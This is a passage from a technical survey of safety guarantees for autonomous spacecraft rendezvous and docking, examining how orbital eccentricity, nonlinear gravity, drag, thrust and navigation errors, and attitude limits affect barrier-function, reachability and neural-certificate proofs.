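The other assumption removed every product of two small quantities from the gravity terms. Willis, Alfriend and D'Amico (2019), in *Second-Order Solution for Relative Motion on Eccentric Orbits in Curvilinear Coordinates*, keep these products. For a circular orbit, their equations add

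along x: (n²/R)(−3x² + 1.5y² + 1.5z²)

along y: 3n²xy/R

along z: 3n²xz/R

At a given distance r from the chief, these accelerations are largest directly above or below it, where they reach 3n²r²/R. At 10 km, the next order of the expansion adds only about 0.2%. The table compares the sizes for a deputy directly above the chief.

| Source | At 100 m (m/s²) | At 10 km (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Full thrust on one axis | 0.083 | 0.083 |
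| Tidal term of the CW equations | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻² |
| Eccentricity of 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Eccentricity of 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Second-order gravity | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

At docking range, eccentricity matters far more than nonlinear gravity. Even on a nearly circular orbit with e = 0.001, the effect of eccentricity at a separation of 100 m is 240 times that of nonlinear gravity. With e = 0.01, the two effects become equal only at a separation of about 240 km.

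### Proofs that rely on braking

The speed-limit proof needs only a small change. The Coriolis terms cancel as before, whatever the turning rate, and the new position terms can speed the deputy up by at most 10en²r. Under full braking, then,

ḣ ≥ F_max/m − 2n·v − 3n²·|x| − 10en²·r

At 100 m and an orbital eccentricity of 0.01, the thrusters can brake 71.9 times as hard as necessary, compared with 72.5 times for a circular orbit. The distance within which the proof holds shrinks from 11.2 km to about 11.1 km. Nonlinear gravity reduces the available braking acceleration by another 3n²r²/R, which is too small to change either figure as rounded here.

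The result also holds for large eccentricities, provided the orbit is closed. In the full Tschauner-Hempel equations, the position terms are strongest at perigee, where they equal (3 + e)μ/R³ per metre of separation. On a closed orbit e is below 1, so this is less than 4μ/R³. For a perigee 200 km above the Earth, that limit is 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ m/s² per metre, less than twice the benchmark's 3n². At 100 m, the benchmark's thrusters can therefore brake at least 59 times as hard as the speed limit requires on any closed Earth orbit that stays above 200 km.

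Stopping-distance barriers need a similar correction. In *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)*, Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026) review barriers whose braking rate is F_max/m − 3n²r − 2nv, where r and v are the largest permitted distance and speed. They see these CW results as a starting point for nonlinear controllers and include a distance limit to keep the spacecraft where the model is valid. On an orbit with eccentricity e, a designer would also subtract 10en²r + 4env from the braking rate. With limits of 1 km and 1 m/s and e = 0.01, this lowers the rate found earlier, 0.078 m/s², by 0.2%.

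Proofs about a particular network need more care, because the network may leave much less margin than the thrusters could provide. In Kresse and colleagues' docking runs, an eccentricity of 0.01 changes the velocity by at most about 0.00004 m/s in one second, which is a hundredth of the looseness their tool already accepts when it divides each second into 10 segments. The proof would probably still hold with this error added to every step, but the published version does not include it.

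Mandal and colleagues' certificate has a smaller margin for error. In each step within its small region, the same eccentricity changes the velocity by up to 10⁻⁵ m/s, while the certificate's value is guaranteed to fall by only 10⁻⁷. If that value changes by more than about 0.01 for each m/s of velocity, the error can cancel the guaranteed decrease. The policy would very likely still dock, because the disturbance is tiny compared with its thrust, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. Marabou would have to check the condition again with the error included.

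### Proofs that rely on coasting

The safety proof for a coasting deputy relied on v² − 3n²x² staying constant. On an eccentric orbit, this quantity changes slowly. If e = 0.01 and the deputy coasts for 500 seconds within 100 m of the chief, it rises by at most about 0.0028 m²/s². A deputy that started on the edge of the coasting set could then reach the chief at up to 0.207 m/s instead of 0.200 m/s. Shrinking the coasting set slightly would repair the proof for those 500 seconds, but no fixed reduction would be enough for a coast of unlimited length.

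The loss is more serious for a backup that parks the deputy on a closed ellipse. The condition ẏ = −2nx gives the deputy the same orbital period as the chief only if the chief's orbit is circular. Suppose the deputy enters what the CW equations describe as a centred ellipse, at position (x, y), when the chief is at angle θ past perigee. To first order in e, its along-track position then shifts in each orbit by

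Δy = −3πe(6x cos θ − y sin θ)

For a deputy 100 m directly above the chief at perigee, in an orbit with e = 0.01, the CW condition requires an along-track velocity of −0.2054 m/s. The formula gives a backward drift of 57 m per orbit, and the exact solution of the Tschauner-Hempel equations gives 58 m. Under the CW model, the deputy would circle the chief forever and never come closer than 100 m, but with the drift it passes within 29 m after about 4 hours and 40 minutes.

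The correct velocity at perigee follows from a condition that Inalhan, Tillerson and How (2002), in *Relative dynamics and control of spacecraft formations in eccentric orbits*, derived for motion that repeats every orbit:

ẏ₀ = −n·x₀·(2 + e)/√((1 + e)(1 − e)³)

For this deputy it is −0.2085 m/s, so the whole drift comes from an error of 3.1 mm/s. Correcting the error takes almost no propellant, but the controller needs the chief's eccentricity and position in its orbit. The corrected path also does not satisfy the relation behind the benchmark's speed limit, because the deputy's speed at perigee is 2.03n times its distance from the chief. The 0.2 m/s allowance covers the excess there for separations up to about 6 km.

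The timing of the manoeuvre matters as much as the eccentricity. A deputy on the y-axis at perigee has x = 0 and sin θ = 0, so the formula predicts no drift. Kolemen and Kasdin (2004), in *Relative Spacecraft Motion*, reach the same conclusion by averaging the effect of eccentricity over an orbit. An emergency backup may have to act at any point in the orbit, so its proof has to cover the worst-case timing.

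Stopping on the y-axis is not a safe way to wait indefinitely either. With e = 0.01, a deputy that comes to rest 100 m from the chief a quarter of an orbit before or after perigee drifts 19 m per orbit, towards the chief if it stopped before perigee and away if it stopped after. A safety argument still works if it includes small corrections or requires the deputy to wait for only a few minutes. For a deputy within 100 m of the chief, flying at 0.2 m/s, the eccentricity moves the coasting path by less than 3 m in 500 seconds, which a larger keep-out zone can absorb.

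### How the drift compares with published errors

Iskender and Ling (2026), in *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Elliptical-Orbit Rendezvous Under Mass Uncertainty*, measured the error of the CW equations on an orbit around Mars with e = 0.204. For a coasting deputy that started 500 m from the target, the CW prediction was off by 8.6 km after one orbit, while the linear equations for eccentric orbits were off by 30 m. The drift calculation above, without the small-e approximation, gives 11.8 km for a deputy that starts 500 m above the target when the target is closest to the planet. The two figures are similar in size, but they need not match because the error depends on the starting position and velocity.

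In nonlinear simulations, Inalhan and colleagues found that ignoring eccentricity caused errors comparable to the disturbances from differential gravity. A designer who models those disturbances, such as the effect of the Earth's oblateness, but assumes a circular orbit may therefore leave out an effect of similar size.

Nonlinear gravity causes far less drift at this range. On a circular orbit, a supposed parking ellipse that reaches 100 m above and below the chief drifts by at most 6.5 cm per orbit. The drift grows with the square of the ellipse's size, so one 100 times as large drifts by up to 650 m per orbit. *Hamilton Jacobi Modelling of Relative Motion for Formation Flying* (Kolemen, Kasdin and Gurfil) corrects the no-drift conditions for both eccentricity and higher-order gravity, and its periodic solutions match numerical integration to about 1 mm per orbit.

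Part of the long-range error comes from measuring along a straight y-axis when the orbit is curved. A point on this axis 10 km ahead of the chief is 6.9 m above the chief's orbit, so a deputy left at rest there falls back by about 260 m per orbit. Willis and colleagues measure distance along the curved orbit instead. The linear equations keep the same form in these coordinates, and adding second-order terms makes the solution about a thousand times as accurate.

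Alfriend and Vadali (2016), in *Relative Motion Modeling and Autonomous Navigation Accuracy*, argue that improving a model's predictions by a few centimetres is no use if navigation is accurate only to tens of centimetres. By that standard, the controller can leave out second-order gravity for a 100 m ellipse. A proof must still include it in the error bound W, but this is easy when the bound is so small.

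### A linear model that changes around the orbit

Eccentricity does not have to be treated as an unknown error. Divide x, y and z by the chief's distance R to get X, Y and Z, and use the true anomaly ν, the chief's actual angle from perigee, in place of time. The Tschauner-Hempel equations for a coasting deputy then become

X″ − 2Y′ − 3X/(1 + e cos ν) = 0

Y″ + 2X′ = 0

Z″ + Z = 0

where primes mean derivatives with respect to ν. Only one coefficient still varies. According to Willis and colleagues, early solutions broke down at e = 0, until Koji Yamanaka and Finn Ankersen removed the problem with an integral that grows steadily with time.

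Their solution gives the *Yamanaka-Ankersen transition matrix*, which maps the state at one orbital position to the coasting state at another. For a circular orbit it reduces to the CW solution. Its entries contain only sines, cosines and that one integral, so a flight computer can evaluate them directly. A single constant of the motion multiplies all the terms that grow with time. If this constant is zero, the path closes, so checking one orbit of coasting again covers all time.

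With thrust included, the one-step map is still one matrix times the state plus another times the thrust, but both matrices depend on where the chief is in its orbit. *Convex Pursuit-Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (2026) uses such maps in a solver that handles both kinds of orbit. *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026) derives another closed-form matrix, for axes aligned with the chief's velocity.

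On an eccentric orbit, an invariant set must account for orbital position. The most precise version is a family of sets, one for each position, in which some admissible thrust always moves the deputy from its current set into the next. With one-second steps, the benchmark's orbit would need about 6,100 sets. A single set that works at every position is simpler but smaller, because it has to allow for the worst case.

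Changing coordinates can remove the time dependence from the coasting motion. *Event-Based Impulsive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Hovering Phases* (2025) describes the deputy by quantities that identify its relative orbit, and defines the set of periodic orbits that stay within the required region. The effect of a thruster pulse on these quantities then depends on when the thruster fires. *Geometric Perspectives on Fundamental Solutions in the Linearized Satellite Relative Motion Problem* (2021) studies *Lyapunov-Floquet transformations*, periodic changes of coordinates that give the coasting equations constant coefficients again. These transformations don't restore the whole CW problem, because the thrust and speed limits vary around the orbit in the new coordinates.

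### What the verification tools would need

The methods in the earlier sections differ in how much they gain from a fixed matrix.

| Method | Change needed for an eccentric orbit |
|---|---|
| Speed-limit filter | Subtract the extra acceleration from the available braking |
| Backup filter with a linear backup | Store a sensitivity matrix for each orbital position as well as each time ahead |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | Add orbital position as a variable, or treat eccentricity as a disturbance |
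| ReLU certificate checked by Marabou | Treat eccentricity as a bounded error at each step |
| Forward reachability | Use a different pair of matrices at each step |
| Quadratic certificate checked with fractions | Check four inequalities instead of one |

Forward reachability adapts easily if the mission fixes the time of docking. The tool computes 40 pairs of matrices for a 40-second run, or 850 for one of Kresse and colleagues' longer runs, and otherwise works as before. If docking may begin anywhere in the orbit, the tool has to repeat the proof for many starting positions or bound the variation and treat it as a disturbance.

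Adding orbital position θ as a state is a greater problem for grid methods, because using 51 points for θ increases the in-plane Hamilton-Jacobi problem from 6.8 million grid points to 345 million. The dynamics also now contain products such as x cos θ, which are not piecewise linear if θ is an input to the Marabou query. Treating these products as a bounded error keeps the query in a form that Marabou accepts, but the certificate must then decrease by more than the error can increase it.

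With Euler steps, the small-e equations make the next state depend linearly on e cos θ and e sin θ, both of which lie between −e and e. A quadratic certificate's value at the next state is a convex function of these two numbers, so its maximum is at a corner of the square they can occupy. Four sums of squares, one for each corner, therefore cover the whole orbit. Jain and colleagues' checker already handles nine cases for thrust limits, so four would be manageable, but a complete proof would also have to bound the terms of order e².

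### Controllers for elliptical orbits

The most explicit guarantees for elliptical rendezvous come from *tube model predictive control*. At every step, the controller plans a trajectory with the Yamanaka-Ankersen matrices and tightens the constraints to leave room for errors. If E is the list of error bounds for the state variables, each step of the plan updates it by

E_next = |A_cl|·E + w_max

where |A_cl| contains the absolute values of the matrix that governs the errors under feedback, and w_max bounds the new disturbance. If the planning problem has a solution and the errors stay within their bounds, the spacecraft obeys the original constraints throughout the planned period.

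Iskender and Ling work out when the error bounds stay finite. They take the largest absolute value of each matrix entry over the orbit and require repeated multiplication by the resulting matrix to shrink every error. For their controller, this condition holds up to an eccentricity of 0.85 with 50 seconds between commands, 0.65 with 200 seconds and 0.25 with 900 seconds. An orbit with e = 0.5 would pass at 300 seconds and fail at 600, so a controller's eccentricity limit is meaningful only when the time step is given.

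They also calculate how far from the target the linear model can be trusted. Its one-step error grows with the square of the separation, and the guarantee no longer holds when that error exceeds the assumed disturbance. For an assumed disturbance of 5 m, the limit is 26.4 km with 300-second steps and 13.2 km with 600-second steps. The first phase of their Mars mission uses 600-second steps and begins 300 km away, where the model's error reaches 2.5 km on the elliptical orbit and 4.3 km on a circular one.

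Describing that phase by differences in orbital elements, the quantities that define each spacecraft's orbit, brought the error back within the allowance. On the circular orbit, it also cut median propellant use from 1,185 kg to 108 kg, with five runs per design. The next phase was already within the limit, and using a model up to 128 times as accurate there changed propellant use by only 0.09%. This is good evidence that a simple limit on separation can show where a better model is needed.

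The complete controller met the 20 cm docking requirement in all 500 simulated transfers on the elliptical orbit and in 499 of 500 on the circular one. The guarantee does not imply these results. The theory includes an invariant set for the end of each plan, designed for the worst orbital position, which would ensure that the next planning problem also has a solution, but the simulations did not use it. Iskender therefore describes the guarantee as conditional, and the controller switches to a simple feedback law with limited thrust when planning fails. In that paper's Monte Carlo tests, tightening the constraints reduced average violations of the safety corridor by more than a factor of ten.

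Learned controllers have weaker guarantees on these orbits. *Constrained Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Kim, Kee and colleagues, 2024) uses a *time shift governor*, which makes the deputy follow the chief's trajectory a little ahead of or behind the chief and gradually reduces the gap. This suits an eccentric orbit well, because a deputy on the chief's orbit has the same period whatever the eccentricity. A deputy following the benchmark's chief at 100 m would need a time shift of about 13 milliseconds, and with e = 0.01 the separation would vary by about 1 m either way.

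A recurrent neural network learns to choose the shift, which usually saves computing time. In simulation, the deputy completed its rendezvous in low Earth orbit and on a highly elliptical Molniya orbit. But a network that approximates an optimiser may not be as safe as the optimiser itself. *CIKAN* (2024), which trains a different kind of network for the same task, leaves for future research the conditions under which the constraints are satisfied and the method converges.

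Other learned docking systems still assume a circular orbit. *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration* (Shao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on 50 demonstrations that include rotation and random disturbances, but simulates translation with the CW equations. By contrast, *Optimal Control with Lyapunov Stability Guarantees for Space Applications* (2025) models rendezvous between elliptical orbits with full nonlinear gravity and a spacecraft mass that decreases as propellant burns. That model does not limit eccentricity or separation, but it must also track the chief's position relative to the Earth, and it lacks the linear one-step map that the docking proofs rely on.

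## Oblateness, drag, thrust errors and navigation errors

A designer who knows the chief's orbit can add most of the effect of eccentricity back to the model. Other errors are harder to predict. The Earth is not a perfect sphere, thin air slows the two spacecraft by different amounts, thrusters push slightly too hard or too weakly, and sensors measure the deputy's position and velocity inexactly. A proof can account for all of these errors, but only if their maximum sizes are specified.

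### How large the errors are

The Earth's equatorial bulge makes gravity vary with latitude. Nearly the same extra pull acts on both spacecraft, so only the difference matters for docking. At a separation of 100 m, that difference ranges from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ m/s².

Differential drag depends on air density and how the spacecraft differ in frontal area and mass. The figures below assume that the 12 kg deputy has 0.055 m² more frontal area than a chief of the same mass. They use typical densities of 3 × 10⁻¹² kg/m³ at 400 km and 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³ at 850 km. Solar activity can change these densities by a factor of ten.

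| Source | Acceleration at 100 m (m/s²) | Velocity change in 40 s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust 5% too strong or weak, at full thrust on one axis | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.17 |
| Thruster misaligned by 1 degree, at full thrust | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.06 |
| Eccentricity of 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0004 |
| Oblateness, at most | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00004 |
| Differential drag at 400 km | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00004 |
| Differential drag at 850 km | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000001 |

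Over a few minutes, thrust errors affect the deputy's motion far more than oblateness or drag does. A 5% error at full thrust is about 4,000 times the largest effect of oblateness. Even when the deputy only hovers 100 m above the chief, using less than 4 millinewtons of thrust, a 5% error is 15 times that effect. At the benchmark's altitude, drag is weaker than the pressure of sunlight on the extra 0.055 m², which causes an acceleration of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ m/s².

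The small steady forces add up over a whole orbit. Suppose a backup controller stops the deputy 100 m behind the chief at an altitude of 400 km and then switches off. The extra drag lowers the deputy's orbit, so it orbits faster and catches up by 41 m in the first orbit. After two and a half hours it passes about 15 m below the chief. At 850 km the same deputy would move only 15 cm in the first orbit.

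A thrust error can cause a larger drift than drag or oblateness if nothing corrects it. A braking burn from 0.4 m/s that is 5% too weak leaves 0.02 m/s, and if that speed is along the track, the spacecraft drifts 370 m in one orbit. But the policy measures the leftover speed a second later and removes it. Drag and oblateness keep acting after the thrusters have shut down permanently, so they matter most for proofs about coasting and waiting.

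A designer can include the average effect of oblateness without losing the simplicity of the CW equations. The usual way is the linear model that Schweighart (2001), in *Development and Analysis of a High Fidelity Linearized J2 Model*, worked out at MIT with Raymond Sedwick. For a coasting deputy, the in-plane equations become

ẍ = (5c² − 2)n²x + 2ncẏ

ÿ = −2ncẋ

where c² = 1 + s. The correction s depends on the orbit's radius and its inclination to the equator. In the benchmark's orbit it is 0.0013 over the equator, −0.0006 over the poles and zero at an inclination of about 55 degrees. The coefficients are still constant, so the exact one-step map survives. The condition for a closed ellipse becomes ẏ = −2ncx. A deputy that uses the CW condition instead, 100 m above the chief in an equatorial orbit, drifts 2.4 m per orbit. The part of the bulge's pull that varies around the orbit is still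 missing from this model, and a proof has to treat it as an error.

Navigation errors don't push the deputy, but they hide how close it is to the limit. If the position may be wrong by e_r and the velocity by e_v, the true margin below the speed limit can be smaller than the measured one by

e_v + 2n·e_r

Velocity errors therefore matter much more than position errors. An error of 1 cm/s uses up as much margin as a position error of 5 m. Near a keep-out zone, position errors matter more, because every centimetre of error reduces the clearance by a centimetre.

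### Building a disturbance into each proof

Let d be the largest possible unmodeled acceleration. Setting d = 0.006 m/s² covers 5% thrust errors on both axes and everything else in the table except misalignment. For comparison, the benchmark's thrusters can brake at 0.083 m/s².

For the speed-limit barrier, the disturbance can lower ḣ by at most d, so the filter's condition becomes

ḣ (from the model) − d ≥ −γh

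and full braking is enough as long as

F_max/m ≥ 2n·v + 3n²·|x| + d

At 100 m, the first two terms on the right require an acceleration of 0.00115 m/s², so the thrusters could counter a disturbance nearly 14 times as large as assumed. The distance within which the proof holds shrinks from 11.2 km to 10.4 km.

The allowance affects routine operation more than one would expect from those figures. With γ = 0.1 per second, the filter now starts to brake when the deputy is still about 0.06 m/s below the limit. Most of this margin is unnecessary while the deputy coasts, because a thruster that is off has no thrust error. A designer can instead make the allowance proportional to the commanded thrust, and the set of permitted commands stays convex.

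Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, calculates a *feasibility reserve*, a number that is positive as long as some safe command exists. In Fikri's test, the filter kept the system safe in all 16 extreme combinations of model errors, but it used up to 1.173 of the 1.18 N·m available, leaving a reserve of only 0.007 N·m. By the same measure, the docking deputy at 100 m has a reserve of about 0.91 N out of 1 N.

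A reachability tool widens its set at every step. If S is the set of possible states now, the next set must contain

Ms + Nπ(s) + w, for every s in S and every w in W

where W allows 0.006 m/s of velocity error and 0.003 m of position error per second. Without help from the controller, these errors add up to 0.24 m/s and 4.8 m over the competition's 40 seconds. A controller that removes 5% of the deputy's velocity every second keeps the velocity error below 0.12 m/s, provided the tool keeps track of which thrust belongs to which state. The first second's disturbance alone could use up nearly all of the 0.007 m/s margin in the competition's worst starting corner.

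In the Hamilton-Jacobi computation, the disturbance becomes an opponent. At every grid point the computation still picks the thrust that is best for safety, and then picks the disturbance that is worst. For an acceleration of at most d in any direction, the second choice subtracts

d · |∇_v V|

from the rate at which the value V changes, where ∇_v is the gradient with respect to velocity. For a deputy that has to stop before a wall, this amounts to braking with 0.077 m/s² instead of 0.083. From 1 m/s, the stopping distance grows from 6.0 m to 6.5 m.

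A learned certificate has to fall at every state that the disturbance could lead to:

V(s) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of the predicted next state

One way to guarantee this is to bound the certificate's *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that V can change per unit of change in the state. If V falls by ε per step without disturbances, it still falls with them as long as δ is less than ε/L. With L = 2 and an error of 0.006 per step, V must fall by more than 0.012 per step without disturbances.

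### Backup controllers under disturbance

Disturbances are a particular problem for a monitor that simulates its backup controller, because they push the real spacecraft off the simulated path. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) surrounds the simulated path with a tube that is certain to contain the real one. The safety margin at each point on the simulated path must exceed the tube's radius times the margin's Lipschitz constant, and the path must end far enough inside the backup set for the end of the tube to fit.

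Their general formula for the radius after τ seconds is

(d/L)·(e^(Lτ) − 1)

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the backup controller. This works for a wide class of nonlinear systems, but it grows exponentially. For a deputy with a fixed braking command, L is about 1 per second in metres and metres per second. With d = 0.006, the radius is 0.9 m after 5 seconds and 130 m after 10. The CW coasting formulas give the actual worst position errors, which are 7.5 cm and 30 cm.

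The difference can change the monitor's decision. In the earlier example of a 10 m keep-out zone, the backup could stop the deputy with about 5 cm to spare. The disturbance can move the deputy by 1.7 cm during the 2.4 seconds of braking, so the command is still safe. The general formula gives 6 cm, so a monitor using it would reject the command. The 2024 paper notes that tighter bounds exist for linear systems and for backups that pull nearby trajectories together.

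The method was tested on a double integrator and on a tumbling spacecraft whose rotation rate had to stay below 1 radian per second. The spacecraft exceeded that limit several times with the standard filter but never with the robust one. The tests did not include CW translation, where the tube would be easier to compute.

Their rotation example also shows that a guarantee can assume more torque than the spacecraft has. The theorem requires a backup controller that can keep the state inside its safe set against every disturbance up to a bound, here 0.1 rad/s². About two of the axes, the available torque of 1 N·m produces only 0.083 rad/s², so a constant disturbance at the bound about either axis would overpower any controller. The theorem's assumption therefore doesn't hold with the printed numbers, although the robust filter coped with the simulated disturbance, which kept changing direction.

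Even when the assumption holds, the filter's quadratic program may have no solution at some states. The spacecraft can then fly the backup controller, which keeps it safe until a solution exists again.

Assuming the worst disturbance all the time makes a filter cautious. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the disturbance in flight from the difference between predicted and measured motion. If the disturbance never exceeds D and never changes faster than D′, the error of their example estimator after t seconds is at most

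e^(−λt)·D + (D′/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the estimator's speed. With D = 0.006 m/s², D′ = 0.0001 m/s³ and λ = 1 per second, the uncertainty falls to 0.00014 m/s² in 5 seconds.

That would be a large gain, but not for thrust error, the disturbance that matters in docking. Thrust error jumps whenever the policy issues a new command, so no useful D′ exists for it. Drag and oblateness do change slowly, but they are already negligible over a few seconds. An estimator for docking would do better to estimate each thruster's strength, which changes slowly. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Spacecraft Safe Robust Control Using Implicit Neural Representation for Geometrically Complex Targets*, also combine an observer with a safety filter that allows for the observer's remaining error. Their safety rule concerns collisions with an irregularly shaped target, and they let the spacecraft exceed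 its speed limits if necessary.

In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) account for navigation errors by putting the tube around the path that starts from the estimated state. The tube has to cover the error in that starting estimate and the later errors that arise because the backup controller also steers by estimates. They prove that a safe command within the thrust limits always exists, assuming bounded measurement noise and no disturbances to the motion. The two earlier papers include disturbances but assume perfect measurements, whereas a docking spacecraft faces both disturbances and measurement noise.

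### What a decrease of 10⁻⁷ can tolerate

Mandal and colleagues proved that their certificate falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. By the Lipschitz argument, the proof alone guarantees a decrease only if the error in the next state is less than 10⁻⁷/L. They don't report L. If L were 1, the limit would be 0.1 micrometres in position and 0.1 micrometres per second in velocity. Oblateness alone can cause a larger error in one second at the edge of their 12 m region.

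Their training set-up gives a rough lower limit on L. Training ended only when the certificate fell by at least 10⁻⁴ at every sampled state outside the docking region. The speed limit keeps the deputy from moving more than about 0.24 m in one step, so L must be at least 0.0004. Even with L that small, the Lipschitz argument covers errors of at most 0.00024 m or m/s per step. One second of full thrust with a 5% error changes the velocity by 0.0042 m/s, about 17 times as much.

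The theorem covers docking under the exact CW map with exact thrust. The Lipschitz argument extends it to small errors, but real thrusters would exceed the allowed error on almost every burn, and docking is then no longer guaranteed. The policy probably still docks, because it receives a new position measurement every second and the spacecraft has ample thrust to correct a 5% error. The certificate may also fall by much more than 10⁻⁷ at every state, since Marabou only checked for a decrease of at least that size. Running the same check with a larger ε, or with the thrust error included, could extend the proof to some of these larger errors without any retraining.

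The filter around the certificate fixes V at 1.2 in the unsafe region, so V jumps at the region's edge and has no Lipschitz constant there. A next state just outside the unsafe region could satisfy the condition, yet a small disturbance could push it into that region. A robust proof therefore has to check separately that the whole neighbourhood of each next state is safe.

### Certificates trained to tolerate errors

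In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained certificates intended to hold for uncertain models and demonstrated them in simulation. According to an MIT laboratory's page, *designing safe and reliable autonomous systems*, one of the tests was a satellite rendezvous, and the controllers matched or beat robust model predictive control with at most a tenth of the computation in flight.

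*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, by Wang and colleagues, adds an exhaustive check. They require V to fall at every state within δ of the predicted one, and use Marabou to find the largest δ for which this holds. They compare standard training with three alternatives:

- limiting the certificate's Lipschitz constant, using a bound computed from the network's weights
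- requiring an extra decrease of L·δ at every training state
- searching for the worst nearby state during training and requiring a decrease there

The task is two-dimensional docking, starting at rest within ±1 m of the chief. The table gives the certified error per step, which applies to each position in metres and each velocity in metres per second. The last two columns give success rates over 10,000 simulated runs where an algorithm picked harmful errors at every step.

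| Training | Certified error, main run | Certified error, mean of five runs | Success with errors up to 0.03 (%) | Success with errors up to 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0094 | 0.0086 | 41 | 34 |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0172 | 0.0163 | 100 | 83 |
| Extra decrease | 0.0156 | 0.0154 | 100 | 86 |
| Worst-case search | 0.0131 | 0.0124 | 51 | 17 |

The best bound, 0.0172 m/s in one second, is large enough to be useful. It corresponds to 0.2 N, so the proof covers thrust errors of up to a fifth of full thrust. The theorem already allows for errors in the controller's output, which the paper leaves to future work, because a thrust error only changes the next state. To cover measurement errors, we also need to know the most that the policy's thrust can change per unit of error. If that were 5 N per unit, the same bound would cover measurement errors of up to 0.04 m and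 0.04 m/s.

Robust training less than doubled the certified error. Much of the improvement over the earlier certificates probably comes from requiring a larger decrease per step. Wang and colleagues looked for the largest decrease that training could achieve, 0.01 per step, and required it even in their standard certificate. When they lowered the requirement to 0.001, the certified error under Lipschitz training fell from 0.012 to 0.003.

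The Lipschitz formula alone would have given ε/L = 0.005. Here L is 2 because the limit of 1 on the network doubles when errors in all four state variables count separately. Marabou certified more than three times that error because it checks the certificate's slope only where the deputy can go. At the largest certified error, though, V has to fall by only 10⁻⁶ per step, so the guaranteed docking time can be very long.

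Every method succeeded in 100% of runs with random errors of up to 0.05, but the standard method failed in two-thirds of runs when an algorithm chose the errors. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor way to estimate how much error a certificate can withstand.

The proof covers less than the benchmark asks for. Its starting region has less than a hundredth of the area of Mandal and colleagues' largest one. The benchmark's speed limit is also missing. A state counts as safe if each velocity component is at most 0.5 m/s, so a deputy could arrive diagonally at 0.7 m/s, with about 12 times the energy of an arrival at 0.2 m/s. (The paper also repeats the misplaced F_x in the one-step map.)

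The paper's headline figure comes from its other task, an inverted pendulum, where the certified error rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084. The 0.0015 baseline came from an unusually poor run. Over five runs, the certified error averaged 0.0042 with standard training and 0.0081 with the best method, a gain of about a factor of two, as in docking.

### Who supplies the bound

Every method in this section relies on error bounds that the method itself can't check. Van Wijk and colleagues (2025) suggest taking the bounds from simulation or test data. This is reasonable, but the largest error seen in a test may be smaller than the largest possible one. Suppose a mission wants at most a 1% chance that any thrust error exceeds the bound during an approach of 850 steps. To support that at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 255,000 test firings with no error above the bound, even if the errors were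 independent.

Navigation errors pose a similar difficulty. Parikh and colleagues locate their small servicing spacecraft by combining radio ranging with inertial sensors in a Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If a designer uses three standard deviations as the bound, each measured quantity will exceed it about 0.27% of the time, or about twice in an 850-step approach. A wider bound makes this rarer but keeps the spacecraft further below the speed limit throughout the flight.

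The consequences of a wrong bound depend on the type of proof. A barrier filter fails gradually. If the real disturbance exceeds the assumed one by Δ, the filter still achieves ḣ ≥ −γh − Δ, as long as it keeps working after the limit is crossed and has enough thrust. So h never falls below −Δ/γ. With γ = 0.1 per second, an excess disturbance of 0.001 m/s² can push the deputy at most 0.01 m/s over the speed limit. A larger γ lowers this maximum.

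A certificate has no such fallback. If the error is larger than δ, V may rise instead of falling, and once V exceeds the threshold β, the conditions do not constrain the next step. The deputy may still be safe, but the proof cannot establish whether it is.

The flight computer can check for a wrong bound by comparing each measured state with the one-step prediction. If the sensors have a velocity error of 1 cm/s, a single comparison will miss a disturbance of 0.006 m/s², but a steady disturbance of that size adds up to an easily visible 6 cm/s in 10 seconds. Some failures are too large for this monitoring to help. A thruster stuck at full power produces 0.083 m/s², and the opposing thruster can at best cancel it, which leaves no thrust for braking along that axis.

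## Attitude: when thrust depends on which way the spacecraft points

The proofs so far assume that the deputy can push with 1 N along any axis of Hill's frame at any moment. A point mass can do this, but a real spacecraft's thrusters are fixed to its body, so the directions in which it can push change as it rotates. Its docking port is on the hull, not at the centre of mass. The camera that tracks the chief has to face it, and a chief that has lost control may tumble. Each of these facts can invalidate a guarantee that holds for a point mass.

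### Turning before braking

Suppose the deputy has a single main thruster at the back and can turn at 1° per second. To brake, it must first turn 180°, which takes three minutes. At 0.2 m/s it travels 36 m in that time, whereas the benchmark's deputy can stop from the same speed in 24 cm. If it starts turning within 36 m of the chief, it cannot stop in time.

At 0.2 m/s the deputy still keeps the speed limit, which is never lower than that, but a faster deputy may break it. If the deputy is 57 m away and coasting towards the chief at the limit there, 0.32 m/s, it arrives just as the turn ends, with 2.5 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.2 m/s. The braking proof fails because it relies on the deputy always being able to thrust against its motion.

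A lower speed limit repairs the proof. If the turn takes T seconds and the tidal term is small, an approaching deputy can always turn and brake in time as long as

speed ≤ (0.2 + 2n·r)/(1 + 2nT)

This limits the deputy to 0.30 m/s at 100 m, instead of 0.41 m/s, and to 0.2 m/s at 36 m or closer.

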